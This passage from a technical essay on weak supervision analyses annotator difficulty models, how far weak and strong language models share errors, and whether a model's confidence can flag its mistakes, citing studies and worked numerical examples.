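| Close to a coin toss | 55% (easiness 0.1) | 55% (difficulty 1.8) |
| Misleading | Impossible | 30% (difficulty 2.85) |

An annotator with an ability of 4 would label the misleading item in the last row correctly 76% of the time. A model can use this to infer the correct label when most votes are wrong, since the label that the most able annotators prefer is probably correct. If all annotators are equally able, the model can't distinguish the misleading item from a fairly easy item of the other class.

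Han and colleagues add a guessing parameter $\lambda$ to the subtractive form, so that the chance of a correct label is at least $\lambda$ instead of falling to zero as difficulty grows. With two classes, setting $\lambda$ to one half, the rate expected from random guessing, restores GLAD's floor. Their prior for $\lambda$ is centred on one half, so the model can treat an item as misleading only if the data shift $\lambda$ below that value.

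### Grebes that look like ducks

A single difficulty per item also assumes that the same items are hard for everyone. Welinder, Branson and colleagues (2010), in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, instead describe each image by several numbers, $x_i$, such as how duck-like its neck and its plumage are. Each annotator has weights $w_j$ for these features and a threshold $\tau_j$:

$$P(\text{annotator } j \text{ answers yes}) = \Phi(w_j \cdot x_i - \tau_j),$$

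where $\Phi$ is an S-shaped curve much like $\sigma$. An image is hard for an annotator if its weighted score lies close to the threshold. If the threshold is in the wrong place, the annotator can be consistently wrong about some images and never hesitate.

To test this, the researchers showed each of 240 photographs to 40 online workers and asked whether they could see a duck. The set had 50 photographs each of mallards, American black ducks, Canada geese and red-necked grebes, and 40 with no clear bird. The fitted model suggested at least three groups of workers. One group separated ducks from everything else, another counted grebes as ducks, and the third counted both grebes and geese as ducks.

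The hard inputs here are identified by species, without using anyone's answers, so this is good evidence that human errors can concentrate on an identifiable kind of input. However, the researchers chose the birds because they expected people to confuse them. A per-class table would hide concentrated errors like these, because a worker who mistook every grebe for a duck and made no other mistakes would just have a 36% error rate on the photographs without ducks.

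A majority vote labeled 68.3% of the photographs correctly, GLAD 60.4% and the multidimensional model 75.4%. GLAD did only slightly better than calling every bird a duck, which would score 58.3%. GLAD cannot represent an annotator's bias towards "yes", and in simulations Welinder and colleagues found that it did worse than a majority vote when annotators' biases varied widely.

They also ran a cleaner test of difficulty. Twenty workers judged whether each of 180 blurred ellipses was more vertical than horizontal. The question has no answer at 45 degrees and should get easier as the angle moves away from 45. The model estimated each ellipse's difficulty from the workers' labels alone, and these estimates closely followed the true angles. This suggests that human errors follow difficulty, at least in a task where difficulty varies along a single known scale.

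### Does modeling difficulty improve the labels?

In a simulation with 50 annotators and 1,000 images, half of them hard, GLAD mislabeled 4.5% of the images, Dawid and Skene's method 8.4% and a majority vote 11.2%. Good annotators were right on 95% of the hard images and bad ones on 54%. Whitehill and colleagues state that good annotators outnumbered bad ones by 25 to 1, but the ratio was probably reversed, because a majority vote among mostly good annotators would almost never be wrong. With either ratio, no simulated annotator was right less than half the time on any group of images, so the simulation did not test GLAD's main limitation.

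They also tried GLAD on real labels. Online workers judged whether 160 photographs showed smiles of real enjoyment, and two certified experts supplied the gold labels. GLAD matched the experts on 78% of the photographs, while a majority vote matched them on 72%. But GLAD also weights annotators by ability, which a majority vote doesn't, so this comparison does not show whether accounting for difficulty helped.

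*Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2017) compared 17 methods on public datasets. The ZC method gives each worker a single accuracy, and GLAD extends ZC with item difficulty, so comparing the two isolates the effect of modelling difficulty.

| Task | Labels per item | Majority vote | ZC | GLAD | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are two products the same? | 3 | 89.7% | 92.8% | 92.2% | 93.7% |
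| Is a tweet positive about a company? | 20 | 93.3% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| How relevant is a document to a topic? | 4.9 | 54.2% | 48.2% | 53.6% | 61.3% |
| How adult is a website? | 8.4 | 36.0% | 35.3% | 36.5% | 36.1% |

Modeling item difficulty made almost no difference on the first two tasks. It raised accuracy by 5 points on document relevance, but that only brought it back to about the level of a majority vote. Dawid and Skene's method beat GLAD on three of the four tasks and took seconds where GLAD took minutes or hours.

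The product task suggests why. Most pairs describe different products, and a worker can safely label a pair as different after spotting one difference. To recognise two descriptions of the same product, a worker has to check every feature. Difficulty therefore depends largely on the class, and a table with a separate error rate for each class can capture this. GLAD instead gives a worker the same ability in both classes.

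Paun and colleagues provide a closer comparison because they tested a version of Dawid and Skene's method that also learns what annotators have in common, both with and without item difficulty. On 800 sentence pairs with ten labels each, where annotators judged whether one sentence implies the other, both versions were right on 93% of the pairs, compared with 92% for the original method and 90% for a majority vote. The one-point gain over the original method therefore doesn't require difficulty, and it was not statistically significant. On two smaller datasets, the original method and the version with difficulty tied, at 99% for word meanings and 94% for the order of events.

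These results are weaker evidence about human errors than they seem. If all annotators have equal positive ability and the classes are equally common, GLAD returns the majority label for every item, regardless of item difficulty. Difficulty can change a label only by changing the weight each annotator gets. So errors could concentrate heavily on hard items even if modeling difficulty barely improved the labels.

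A more direct test is to predict annotators' labels that the model has not seen. Including item difficulty slightly improved these predictions on word meanings, but the model without it did slightly better on the other two datasets. Han and colleagues checked whether labels simulated from a fitted model resemble the real ones. They used a set of sentence pairs and a set of dental X-rays that five dentists had each examined for early decay. The data were incompatible with Dawid and Skene's model but not with a version that included item effects. Difficulty is therefore detectable in real labels, even though including it in a model rarely produces better labels.

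### Too few labels per item

In the product data, the average worker supplied 142 labels, enough to estimate their error rates fairly well, but each pair of products received only three, far too few to measure its difficulty. Even if the true labels and everyone's ability were known, the difficulty of an item that 80% of people get right would have a standard error of about 1.4 with three labels, 0.8 with ten and 0.25 with a hundred. These figures are on the scale where difficulty is subtracted from ability. Han and colleagues start by assuming that difficulties on this scale have a standard deviation of only 1, which is less than the standard error with three labels. Paun and colleagues could not fit item difficulties on a dataset from an online word game, although its items had a median of seven labels.

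A few labels per item can still show that some items are harder than others, but not which ones. Suppose five annotators with the error rates used above label the thousand reviews. A model that treats every review as equally hard, fitted to match how often pairs of annotators agree, would predict different vote splits from the ones the annotators produce.

| Split of the five votes | Reviews expected without difficulty | Actual reviews | Hard reviews among them |
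|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 738 | 751 | 17 |
| 4 to 1 | 231 | 192 | 39 |
| 3 to 2 | 31 | 57 | 44 |

The excess of narrow splits shows that hard reviews exist as a group, but more than half of them are not among the narrow splits. On 17 of them, all five annotators agree, nearly always on the wrong label. Adding annotators would not fix this, because a single annotator mislabels 70% of the hard reviews and a majority of five mislabels 84%. A hundred votes per review would make the estimates precise, but most hard reviews would look like moderately easy reviews of the other class. An expert or a more able annotator has to examine them.

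### Where language models and people disagree

Several recent studies compare language models' labeling mistakes with those of people. The largest, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), replicates the labeling in 14 political science papers with 13 language models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. Models and people disagreed mostly on texts where people also disagreed with each other.

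Some of that overlap is unavoidable, because when three coders are not unanimous, at least one of them disagrees with whatever a model answers. A model that always chose the majority label would disagree with coders only on the non-unanimous texts. The models also disagreed with each other considerably more on the texts that divided people, which is more informative because disagreement among coders does not by itself make models disagree with each other. Clarifying a vague codebook reduced disagreement among people and among the more capable models, so at least some of the shared difficulty came from the instructions.

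Other studies compare whole categories. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), two people and several models recorded features of rituals, such as whether participants sang or marched in time. Agreement between the two people correlated at 0.61 with the models' F1, which combines the share of a feature's occurrences that a model finds with the share of its finds that are right. Average F1 was 0.57 for singing, where the people agreed almost perfectly (κ = 0.92), and 0.31 for the two features on which they agreed least. Doubtful gold labels may explain part of that drop. The models' errors also differed systematically from the human ones. Average agreement between models was 0.23, far lower than between people.

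*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that people and models labeling evaluative language in TED talks struggled with the same two categories, judgements of behaviour and appreciation of things. They may still have mislabeled different sentences within those categories.

People and models differ on rare categories. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), annotators marked errors in translated texts. Agreement was lower for minor errors than for major ones, both between people and between people and models. For most types of error, people agreed with each other more than with the models, which had particular trouble with the rarer types. For awkward phrasing, agreement was 0.19 between rounds of human annotation and between 0.01 and 0.13 for the four models. The researchers suggest that rare types of error may be underrepresented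 in the models' training data, a disadvantage that a trained human annotator with written guidelines might not share.

This matters for methods that use human errors to predict those of a model. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) has two additional people label a small sample and uses their systematic errors to estimate how many of a language model's errors come from ambiguity in the task. It assumes that both people and models make such errors consistently, which the political science study partly supports. A model's failures on rare but clear-cut cases would not show up in the human sample, so one would have to look for them separately.

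## How often does the strong model err on the same inputs?

A weak model's mistakes may predict where a strong model will fail better than people's mistakes do. Two rates describe how much the two models' errors overlap: how often the strong model errs on inputs the weak model gets wrong, and how often the weak model errs on inputs the strong model gets wrong. The strong model here is trained on gold labels, so these rates do not show whether a student trained on weak labels copies its supervisor's mistakes.

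### Two rates from one overlap

In the example of the thousand reviews, the strong model errs on 27% of the reviews the weak model gets wrong (28.4 of 106), and the weak model errs on 58% of those the strong model gets wrong (28.4 of 49). If they erred independently, the rates would be 4.9% and 10.6%. Both are about 5.5 times what chance would produce, and this factor is always the same for the two rates:

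$$\frac{P(S \mid W)}{P(S)} = \frac{P(W \mid S)}{P(W)} = \frac{P(W \text{ and } S)}{P(W)\,P(S)},$$

where $W$ means that the weak model errs and $S$ that the strong model does.

The two rates differ only because the weak model makes 2.2 times as many errors as the strong model (106 versus 49). Even if the weak model also got every review wrong that the strong model did, those reviews would account for only 46% of the weak model's errors.

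The 58% figure is the relevant one for finding the strong model's failures. For training on weak labels, the 27% matters more, because the other 73% of the wrong labels are on reviews that the strong model could have classified correctly. If the strong model made only 10 errors, it could repeat at most 9% of the weak model's errors.

### The same input or the same wrong answer?

On a question with more than two options, two models can both be wrong but choose different answers. Many published figures on shared errors measure only how often two models choose the same wrong option when both err, not how often both err.

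*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest such comparison. It covers 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from a HuggingFace leaderboard, most with ten options, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give 13% and 33%.

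The researchers then used regression to estimate what makes two models agree on wrong answers. On the HuggingFace data, agreement was about 7 points higher if the models had the same developer and 8 points higher if they had the same base architecture. On HELM, a shared developer added 2 points. Accuracy also mattered, and the coefficients give these estimates for models from different developers:

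| Accuracy of the two models | HuggingFace | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Both one standard deviation above average | 45% | 74% |
| One above, one below | 38% | 58% |
| Both one standard deviation below average | 39% | 52% |

So two accurate models agree on wrong answers more often than an accurate model and an inaccurate one do. On the HuggingFace data, a larger difference in size lowered agreement further, by about 2 points per standard deviation.

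The comparison with random choice overstates how much the models have in common. Suppose each question has one tempting wrong option that attracts 80% of wrong answers, while the other two attract 10% each. Two models that choose independently with these odds will agree 66% of the time when both err. Faulty answer keys also inflate agreement, just as they inflate κ. Some pairs may also be nearly the same model. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

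Tieman and Markou (2026) use a stricter baseline in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They had 38 models answer ten benchmarks five times. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often wrong answers to a question coincide. Pairs still shared wrong answers more often than this baseline, by about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. They acknowledge that their measure combines how often both models err with how often the models' wrong answers then match.

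Weak and strong models may also choose wrong answers in different ways. In *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogies, a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters tended to choose wrong options that nearly fit, while the errors of one with 270 million were spread evenly, as if it were guessing. Models can also agree for reasons unrelated to the question. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, due mainly to one small model, and there was only slight evidence of any other pattern.

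The effect of training on a wrong weak label depends first on whether the strong model errs on the same input. Suppose the correct answer is A and the weak label is B. If the strong model would choose A, it could in principle overcome the wrong label. If it would choose C, both models are wrong, but their disagreement is a reason to check the label. If it would choose B, the label supports its mistake, and the error is harder to detect because the models agree.

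Shared errors also affect tests that use one model's answers as the answer key. Kim and colleagues found that such a key inflates the scores of less accurate models and lowers those of more accurate ones. In the film review example, the strong model is right on 95.1% of the reviews but agrees with only 90.2% of the weak labels.

### Do more capable models make more similar mistakes?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use CAPA, an extension of error consistency (κ) that distinguishes between different wrong answers and takes account of how close each model came to another answer. It starts from the chance that answers drawn at random from the two models' probabilities would match:

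$$c^{p}_{obs} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\,\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o),$$

where $D$ is the set of questions and $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the models give option $o$ on question $x$. CAPA then corrects for chance as κ does, except that it expects independent models to spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. With two classes and no probabilities, it equals κ.

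Suppose one model gives two options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and another gives them 0.49 and 0.51. κ counts these as opposite answers, although both models are nearly undecided. If each model sampled its answer from its probabilities, the two answers would match about 50% of the time. If the second model instead gave the first option 0.99, both models would favour that option, but the chance of a match would rise only to about 51%.

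Because CAPA uses the models' probabilities, it depends on their confidence as well as on shared mistakes. On two-option questions, two identical models that always give the correct option a probability of 0.6 agree 52% of the time. That equals CAPA's chance level, so their similarity score is 0. If they instead answered with certainty and were right on the same 60% of questions, their score would be 1.

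Goel and colleagues divided 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On both benchmarks, the more accurate models were more similar to each other. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. For example, the CAPA between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04 for the base versions and 0.17 for the instruction-trained versions. Goel and colleagues suggest that models may have trained on similar instructions, but greater confidence could also contribute. They report consistent trends with other similarity measures, so confidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

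They also tested whether difficulty explains the trend. They sorted questions by the share of models that answered correctly and found nearly the same average similarity at every level, with a slight rise on the hardest questions. If shared difficulty alone produced the overlap, similarity should largely disappear among equally hard questions, as it does within the easy and hard reviews in the thousand-review example. The result is therefore evidence that difficulty alone doesn't explain the overlap. But equally hard questions can still have tempting wrong options, which raise CAPA, so the test is weaker evidence about how often two models err on the same questions.

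Models of similar strength share errors on numerical questions too. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of an unfamiliar quantity. The models' average errors on each question correlated at 0.83, or 0.64–0.67 after limiting the influence of extreme questions. Models from the same family did not have clearly more similar errors than other models, and suspected mistakes in the answer key explained little of the overlap.

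High correlations between forecasting errors are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. An error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome (0 or 1), so every model's error contains the same outcome. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters who know nothing about them choose probabilities independently, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.8, so the reported figure does not establish that the three models share mistaken beliefs.

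### Weak supervisors and gold-trained strong models

None of these comparisons gives the two rates for a weak model and the strong model it would supervise, but another experiment by Goel and colleagues does so indirectly. They fine-tuned four weak models (1 to 3 billion parameters) and three strong ones (7 to 9 billion) on gold labels for 15 two-class language tasks. On average, the weak models were right on 79.2% of test examples and the strong ones on 86.3%. At least one of the two was right on 89.2%, so both were wrong on 10.8%.

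These averages imply that the strong model erred on 52% of the examples the weak model got wrong (10.8 / 20.8), and the weak model on 79% of those the strong model got wrong (10.8 / 13.7). Because the strong model made fewer errors, the first figure could have been at most 66% (13.7 / 20.8). The overlap is much greater than in the film review example, but the strong model still got nearly half of the weak model's errors right.

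Some of this overlap probably reflects differences between tasks, since both models err more on a hard task than on an easy one. The overlap also depends on chance in training. Fine-tuning on a different random half of the data changed about 10% of predictions. If the strong model's predictions changed that often between runs while its accuracy stayed the same, a second run would repeat only about 64% of the first run's errors. The second run would therefore make some of the weak model's errors that the first run avoided.

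The experiment also covers a narrow range of ability. Goel and colleagues tried three other weak models, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, but dropped them because they were less accurate on some tasks than the strong models were before training on weak labels. Including these models would probably have added some of the widest gaps in ability between weak and strong models.

### Pairs far apart in capability

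*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compares models that differ much more in ability. Each model judged which of two responses was better, so there was only one possible wrong answer. Five small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, were right on 66% of 400 pairs from the RewardBench dataset, while six frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, were right on 89%.

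Errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different developers and 0.20 between small models, but only 0.07 between a frontier model and a small one. Given the models' average accuracies, a correlation of 0.07 implies that a frontier model errs on about 14% of the pairs that a small model gets wrong, only slightly above its error rate of 11% on all pairs. Similarly, a small model errs on about 43% of the pairs that a frontier model gets wrong, compared with 34% of all pairs.

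The gap in accuracy limits the correlation between a small and a frontier model to about 0.49, but 0.07 is still very low. If both groups found the same pairs hard, as both models do in the thousand-review example, the correlation would be about √(0.20 × 0.42), or 0.29. The small models therefore seem to share some difficulties, and the frontier models seem to share largely different ones.

Two further results support this interpretation. On 14 of the 400 pairs, at least five of the six frontier models failed. An average of 4.4 of the ten small judges (five models with two prompts each) failed on these pairs, compared with 3.7 overall. Hossain and colleagues also adjusted the correlation between frontier models for difficulty. The correlation barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.467, when they measured difficulty by the small models' errors, but it fell to 0.28 when they used the errors of other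 frontier models.

This comparison calls for caution because the small models scored not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and random errors cannot overlap much with another model's errors. Wrong gold labels could also produce part of the pattern, because accurate models would tend to give the same correct answer and be marked wrong, while weak models' answers would vary. The researchers found that randomly changing labels hardly affected the correlation between small models, but frontier models make fewer errors, so a few wrong labels could affect their correlation more.

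On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the frontier models were right on only 68% and the small ones on 65%. The correlation between a small and a frontier model was 0.17 there, still well below the 0.42 between frontier models from different developers.

In its economic model of expert services, *Three Ceilings* (2026) makes the opposite assumption, that progress removes errors peculiar to one AI system faster than errors that systems share. If weak models also made these shared errors, a weak model should be wrong on a growing fraction of the inputs that the strong model still gets wrong. The RewardBench results suggest that these errors are shared mostly among strong models.

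The overlap can also be small on a single kind of question. *FailureScope* (2026) reports that smaller open models failed every task in a group of word problems about people's ages, while models available through commercial interfaces failed between 0% and 20%. The strong models therefore repeated at most a fifth of the weak models' errors.

The table gives the two rates for real pairs. The BERT row uses Zhong and colleagues' comparison of single runs, and the two judging rows are estimates from average accuracies and correlations. If errors were independent, the last two columns would equal the strong and weak error rates.

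| Weak and strong models | Weak error rate | Strong error rate | Strong model errs where the weak one does | Weak model errs where the strong one does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base and BERT-large, MNLI | 18.6% | 16.1% | 62% | 72% |
| 1–3 billion and 7–9 billion parameters, 15 tasks | 20.8% | 13.7% | 52% | 79% |
| Small and frontier judges, PKU-SafeRLHF | 35% | 32% | 43% | 47% |
| Small and frontier judges, RewardBench | 34% | 11% | 14% | 43% |

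The strong model repeats the smallest share of weak errors where the gap in accuracy is widest. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that makes few errors cannot repeat many. The rows also differ in task and training, and nobody fine-tuned the judges on gold labels for the task, so the table does not show how overlap changes with the gap alone. Measuring that would require a fixed task, one gold-trained strong model and a series of weak models of increasing ability, each trained several times. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment for language models.

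Someone with gold labels can measure both rates for a particular pair of models. If the strong model errs on about 30% of the weak model's errors, estimating that rate from a sample of 200 such errors gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If the weak model is wrong 10.6% of the time, finding 200 errors takes about 1,900 gold labels.

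## Does a weak model's confidence reveal its errors?

A classifier usually gives a probability with each label. Confidence here means the probability of the label the model chose, not of the gold label as on a data map, so computing it doesn't require gold labels. If a weak model's wrong labels were mostly its low-confidence ones, an expert could check those first, or researchers could leave them out of training.

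### Calibration and ranking

A model is *calibrated* if it is right as often as its confidence implies, for example on 80% of the inputs where it is 80% confident. The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the inputs into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\rvert,$$

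where $n_b$ of the $N$ inputs fall in bin $b$.

Finding errors requires lower confidence on wrong answers than on right ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this as the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The weak model in the running example is right on 89.4% of the thousand reviews. Suppose it reports 89.4% confidence on every review. Its ECE is then 0, even though it is right on only 30% of the hard tenth. Its confidence cannot help anyone find an error because it is the same on every review. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, describe such predictions as perfectly calibrated but uninformative. The table compares this model with two others that give the same labels.

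| Confidence on easy reviews | Confidence on hard reviews | ECE | AUROC | Errors among the 100 least confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89.4% | 89.4% | 0 | 0.50 | About 11 |
| 96% | 50% | 0.02 | 0.81 | 70 |
| 99% | 98% | 0.095 | 0.81 | 70 |

The last model has the worst calibration, but its confidences are as useful for finding errors as the second model's, because only their order matters for this. The second model cannot reach an ECE of 0 with its output probabilities, because with two classes the chosen label always has a probability of at least 50%, and these labels are right 30% of the time.

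Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that recalibration cannot improve the ranking if it preserves the order of the confidences. One such method, *temperature scaling*, divides the log-odds of each confidence $c$ by a constant $T$:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log\left(c/(1-c)\right)}{T}\right).$$

With $T = 2$, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%. A confidence above 50% stays above 50% however large $T$ is. *Platt scaling* also adds a constant to the log-odds, which removes this limit. Gemma3-1B, one of the models Shen tested, answered only 25.5% of a set of school science questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.262 and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030, but the AUROC stayed at 0.516 with both. After Platt scaling, the model was well calibrated, but its confidence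 was still nearly useless for finding errors.

An AUROC somewhat above 0.5 is also of limited use for finding errors. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, checking the 100 least confident reviews would find about 18 of the 106 errors at an AUROC of 0.6 and about 27 at 0.7, compared with 11 if the reviews were chosen at random.

### Calibration on unfamiliar inputs

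Ovadia and colleagues trained image classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortion grew. On CIFAR-10, the median expected calibration error (ECE) over the distorted versions was 0.127, and a quarter of the versions had an ECE above 0.288. Temperature scaling, fitted on undistorted images, lowered the median to 0.049 and the upper quartile to 0.180. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks lowered them further, to 0.037 and 0.110. Doubling the number of filters in a network did not help under medium or strong distortion, so the benefit of averaging does not come simply from having more parameters.

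Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, ran a similar test on text. They trained four models on SNLI and tested them on both SNLI and MNLI. They did the same with SWAG, where a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a sentence, and HellaSWAG, a harder version whose examples exploit weaknesses of pretrained models. The table gives ECE in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

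| Model | Parameters | SNLI (familiar) | MNLI (unfamiliar) | SWAG (familiar) | HellaSWAG (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 0.4 million | 1.0 | 8.8 | 6.0 | 40.4 |
| ESIM | 4 million | 1.3 | 12.8 | 7.0 | 19.6 |
| BERT | 110 million | 2.5 | 7.0 | 2.5 | 12.6 |
| RoBERTa | 110 million | 1.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 11.9 |

Every model was less well calibrated on unfamiliar data. The two small models were the worst calibrated on it, but they also lacked pretraining, so the comparison can't show whether their size was the cause.

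Correcting the problem requires labels from the new data. The best temperature for BERT was 0.99 on SWAG and 3.61 on HellaSWAG, and with the temperature fitted on SWAG, its ECE on HellaSWAG was still 12.8 points. Training BERT towards softer targets, such as 90% instead of 100%, reduced the ECE on HellaSWAG to 5.7 points but raised it on SWAG from 2.5 to 10.0. This would be expected from a method that lowers confidence on easy and hard inputs alike.

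A weak supervisor fine-tuned for its task resembles BERT in this experiment, so its average confidence may be close to its accuracy when it labels data similar to its training data. Desai and Durrett did not measure AUROC, so their results do not show how well BERT's confidence separates its errors from its correct answers.

### Small language models

Recent studies mostly test general-purpose language models without fine-tuning them. Shen had 11 models answer multiple-choice questions from ARC and TruthfulQA and state a confidence from 0 to 100. Many of the wrong options in TruthfulQA are common misconceptions. The correct option came first in all 817 questions in the version of TruthfulQA that Shen started with, so Shen shuffled the options before testing.

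| Parameters | ARC: ECE | ARC: AUROC | TruthfulQA: ECE | TruthfulQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 1–1.5 billion | 0.21–0.69 | 0.49–0.53 | 0.41–0.68 | 0.49–0.50 |
| 3–4 billion | 0.22–0.24 | 0.53–0.55 | 0.39–0.54 | 0.47–0.54 |
| 7–8 billion | 0.04–0.16 | 0.54–0.58 | 0.21–0.40 | 0.52–0.58 |
| 12–14 billion | 0.02–0.07 | 0.51–0.66 | 0.13–0.26 | 0.63–0.64 |

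Calibration improves greatly with size, but mostly because accuracy rises. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both sets, and larger models' accuracy came closer to it. Gemma3-12B resembles the hypothetical model that reports 89.4% on everything. It answered 89.2% of the ARC questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.07, but its AUROC was 0.51, barely above chance.

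The AUROC values slightly below 0.5 do not show that small models are more confident when wrong. With 617 test questions, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.02, so even the lowest value, 0.468, could be due to chance.

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. Within the Qwen3 family, the 0.6B and 1.7B models often did little better than chance at separating right from wrong answers. Larger models did better, but the gains levelled off, and the 8B model was competitive with much larger ones. Across all 80 models, ECE and AUROC were almost uncorrelated, so a low ECE is a poor guide to whether a model's confidence can be used to find its errors.

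### Overconfidence on hard inputs

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the *hard–easy effect*. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tests 11 language models for this effect. In the main test, a model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability.

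With the 1-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With the 20-year margin, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The researchers also measured how fast overconfidence rises with difficulty, on a scale where about 1 means that confidence does not respond to difficulty and 0 means that it falls as much as accuracy does. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, scored 0.94, and the 70-billion-parameter version scored 0.87. The five models designed for step-by-step reasoning averaged 0.17. Those models also differ from the others in age and developer, so the reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

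Even a calibrated model can show this pattern, depending on how the inputs are grouped. Grouping them by whether the model was right guarantees it. The model that assigns 89.4% confidence to every review has an ECE of 0, yet it is overconfident by 89.4 points on its errors, where its accuracy is 0%, and underconfident by 10.6 points on its correct answers. High average confidence on errors is therefore not evidence of miscalibration. Difficulty scores based on the model's own errors cause a milder version of the same problem.

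Grouping inputs by an outside measure of difficulty can also produce the pattern if the model doesn't have access to that measure. The same model is overconfident by 59.4 points on the hard reviews and underconfident by 6.6 points on the easy ones, and the two cancel because there are nine times as many easy reviews. Research on perception gives the same explanation for people and animals. According to *Relation between Belief and Performance in Perceptual Decision Making*, the pattern can arise when the experimenter sorts trials by difficulty and the observer doesn't know how difficult each trial is. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* derives the pattern from a model that averages over all the stimuli that might be present.

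Neither explanation accounts for much of the life expectancy result. The researchers set the difficulty without using the models' answers, and the prompt stated the margin. Michael and colleagues think the effect occurs because confidence is a noisy signal that responds less to difficulty than accuracy does.

If a model's confidence falls on hard inputs but not by enough, recalibration can correct the confidence values, and the ranking of inputs by confidence may already be good. If its confidence is no lower on hard inputs than on easy ones, recalibration will not separate the two.

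### Comparing the signals

A model's probabilities and its stated confidence can rank the same answers differently. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) compares several confidence signals in five models. One is the average log-probability of the words in the answer. Another, P(True), is the probability that the model says "yes" when asked whether its own answer is correct. A third method samples four answers, has the model choose the best, and takes the probability that it judges this answer correct, minus the probability it gives to "none of the above".

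The table shows the AUROC of each signal for the smallest model, Ministral-3-3B, and for GPT-4.1. MedMCQA consists of questions from medical entrance exams.

| Signal | Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | Ministral-3-3B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Output probability | GPT-4.1 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| P(True) | Ministral-3-3B | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | GPT-4.1 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
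| Choice among four samples | Ministral-3-3B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Choice among four samples | GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

GPT-4.1 was at least nearly twice as accurate as the small model, but on MMLU and MedMCQA the small model's confidence ranked its wrong answers below its right ones at least as well as GPT-4.1's did. Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that how well confidence ranks answers does not depend on model size.

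That conclusion is probably too broad. Their smallest model has 3 billion parameters, while the near-chance results of Tao and colleagues and of Shen are mostly for models below 2 billion. They also use the best of nine signals for each model and dataset, selected on the same questions used for evaluation, which somewhat inflates every model's results. A small model also gets many questions wrong because it has plainly learned nothing about the subject, and these errors may be easier to flag than those that remain in a strong model. Still, Shen's 3- and 4-billion-parameter models reached at most 0.55 with stated confidence, so the choice of signal may matter more than size once a model is large enough.

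Tao and colleagues found that a second model's scores of hedging words such as "probably" distinguished wrong answers from right ones better on average than output probability or stated confidence. Small models did surprisingly well on this measure, but this had little to do with doubt. They often failed to follow the instructions, and the second model rated those responses, many of which were wrong, as uncertain.

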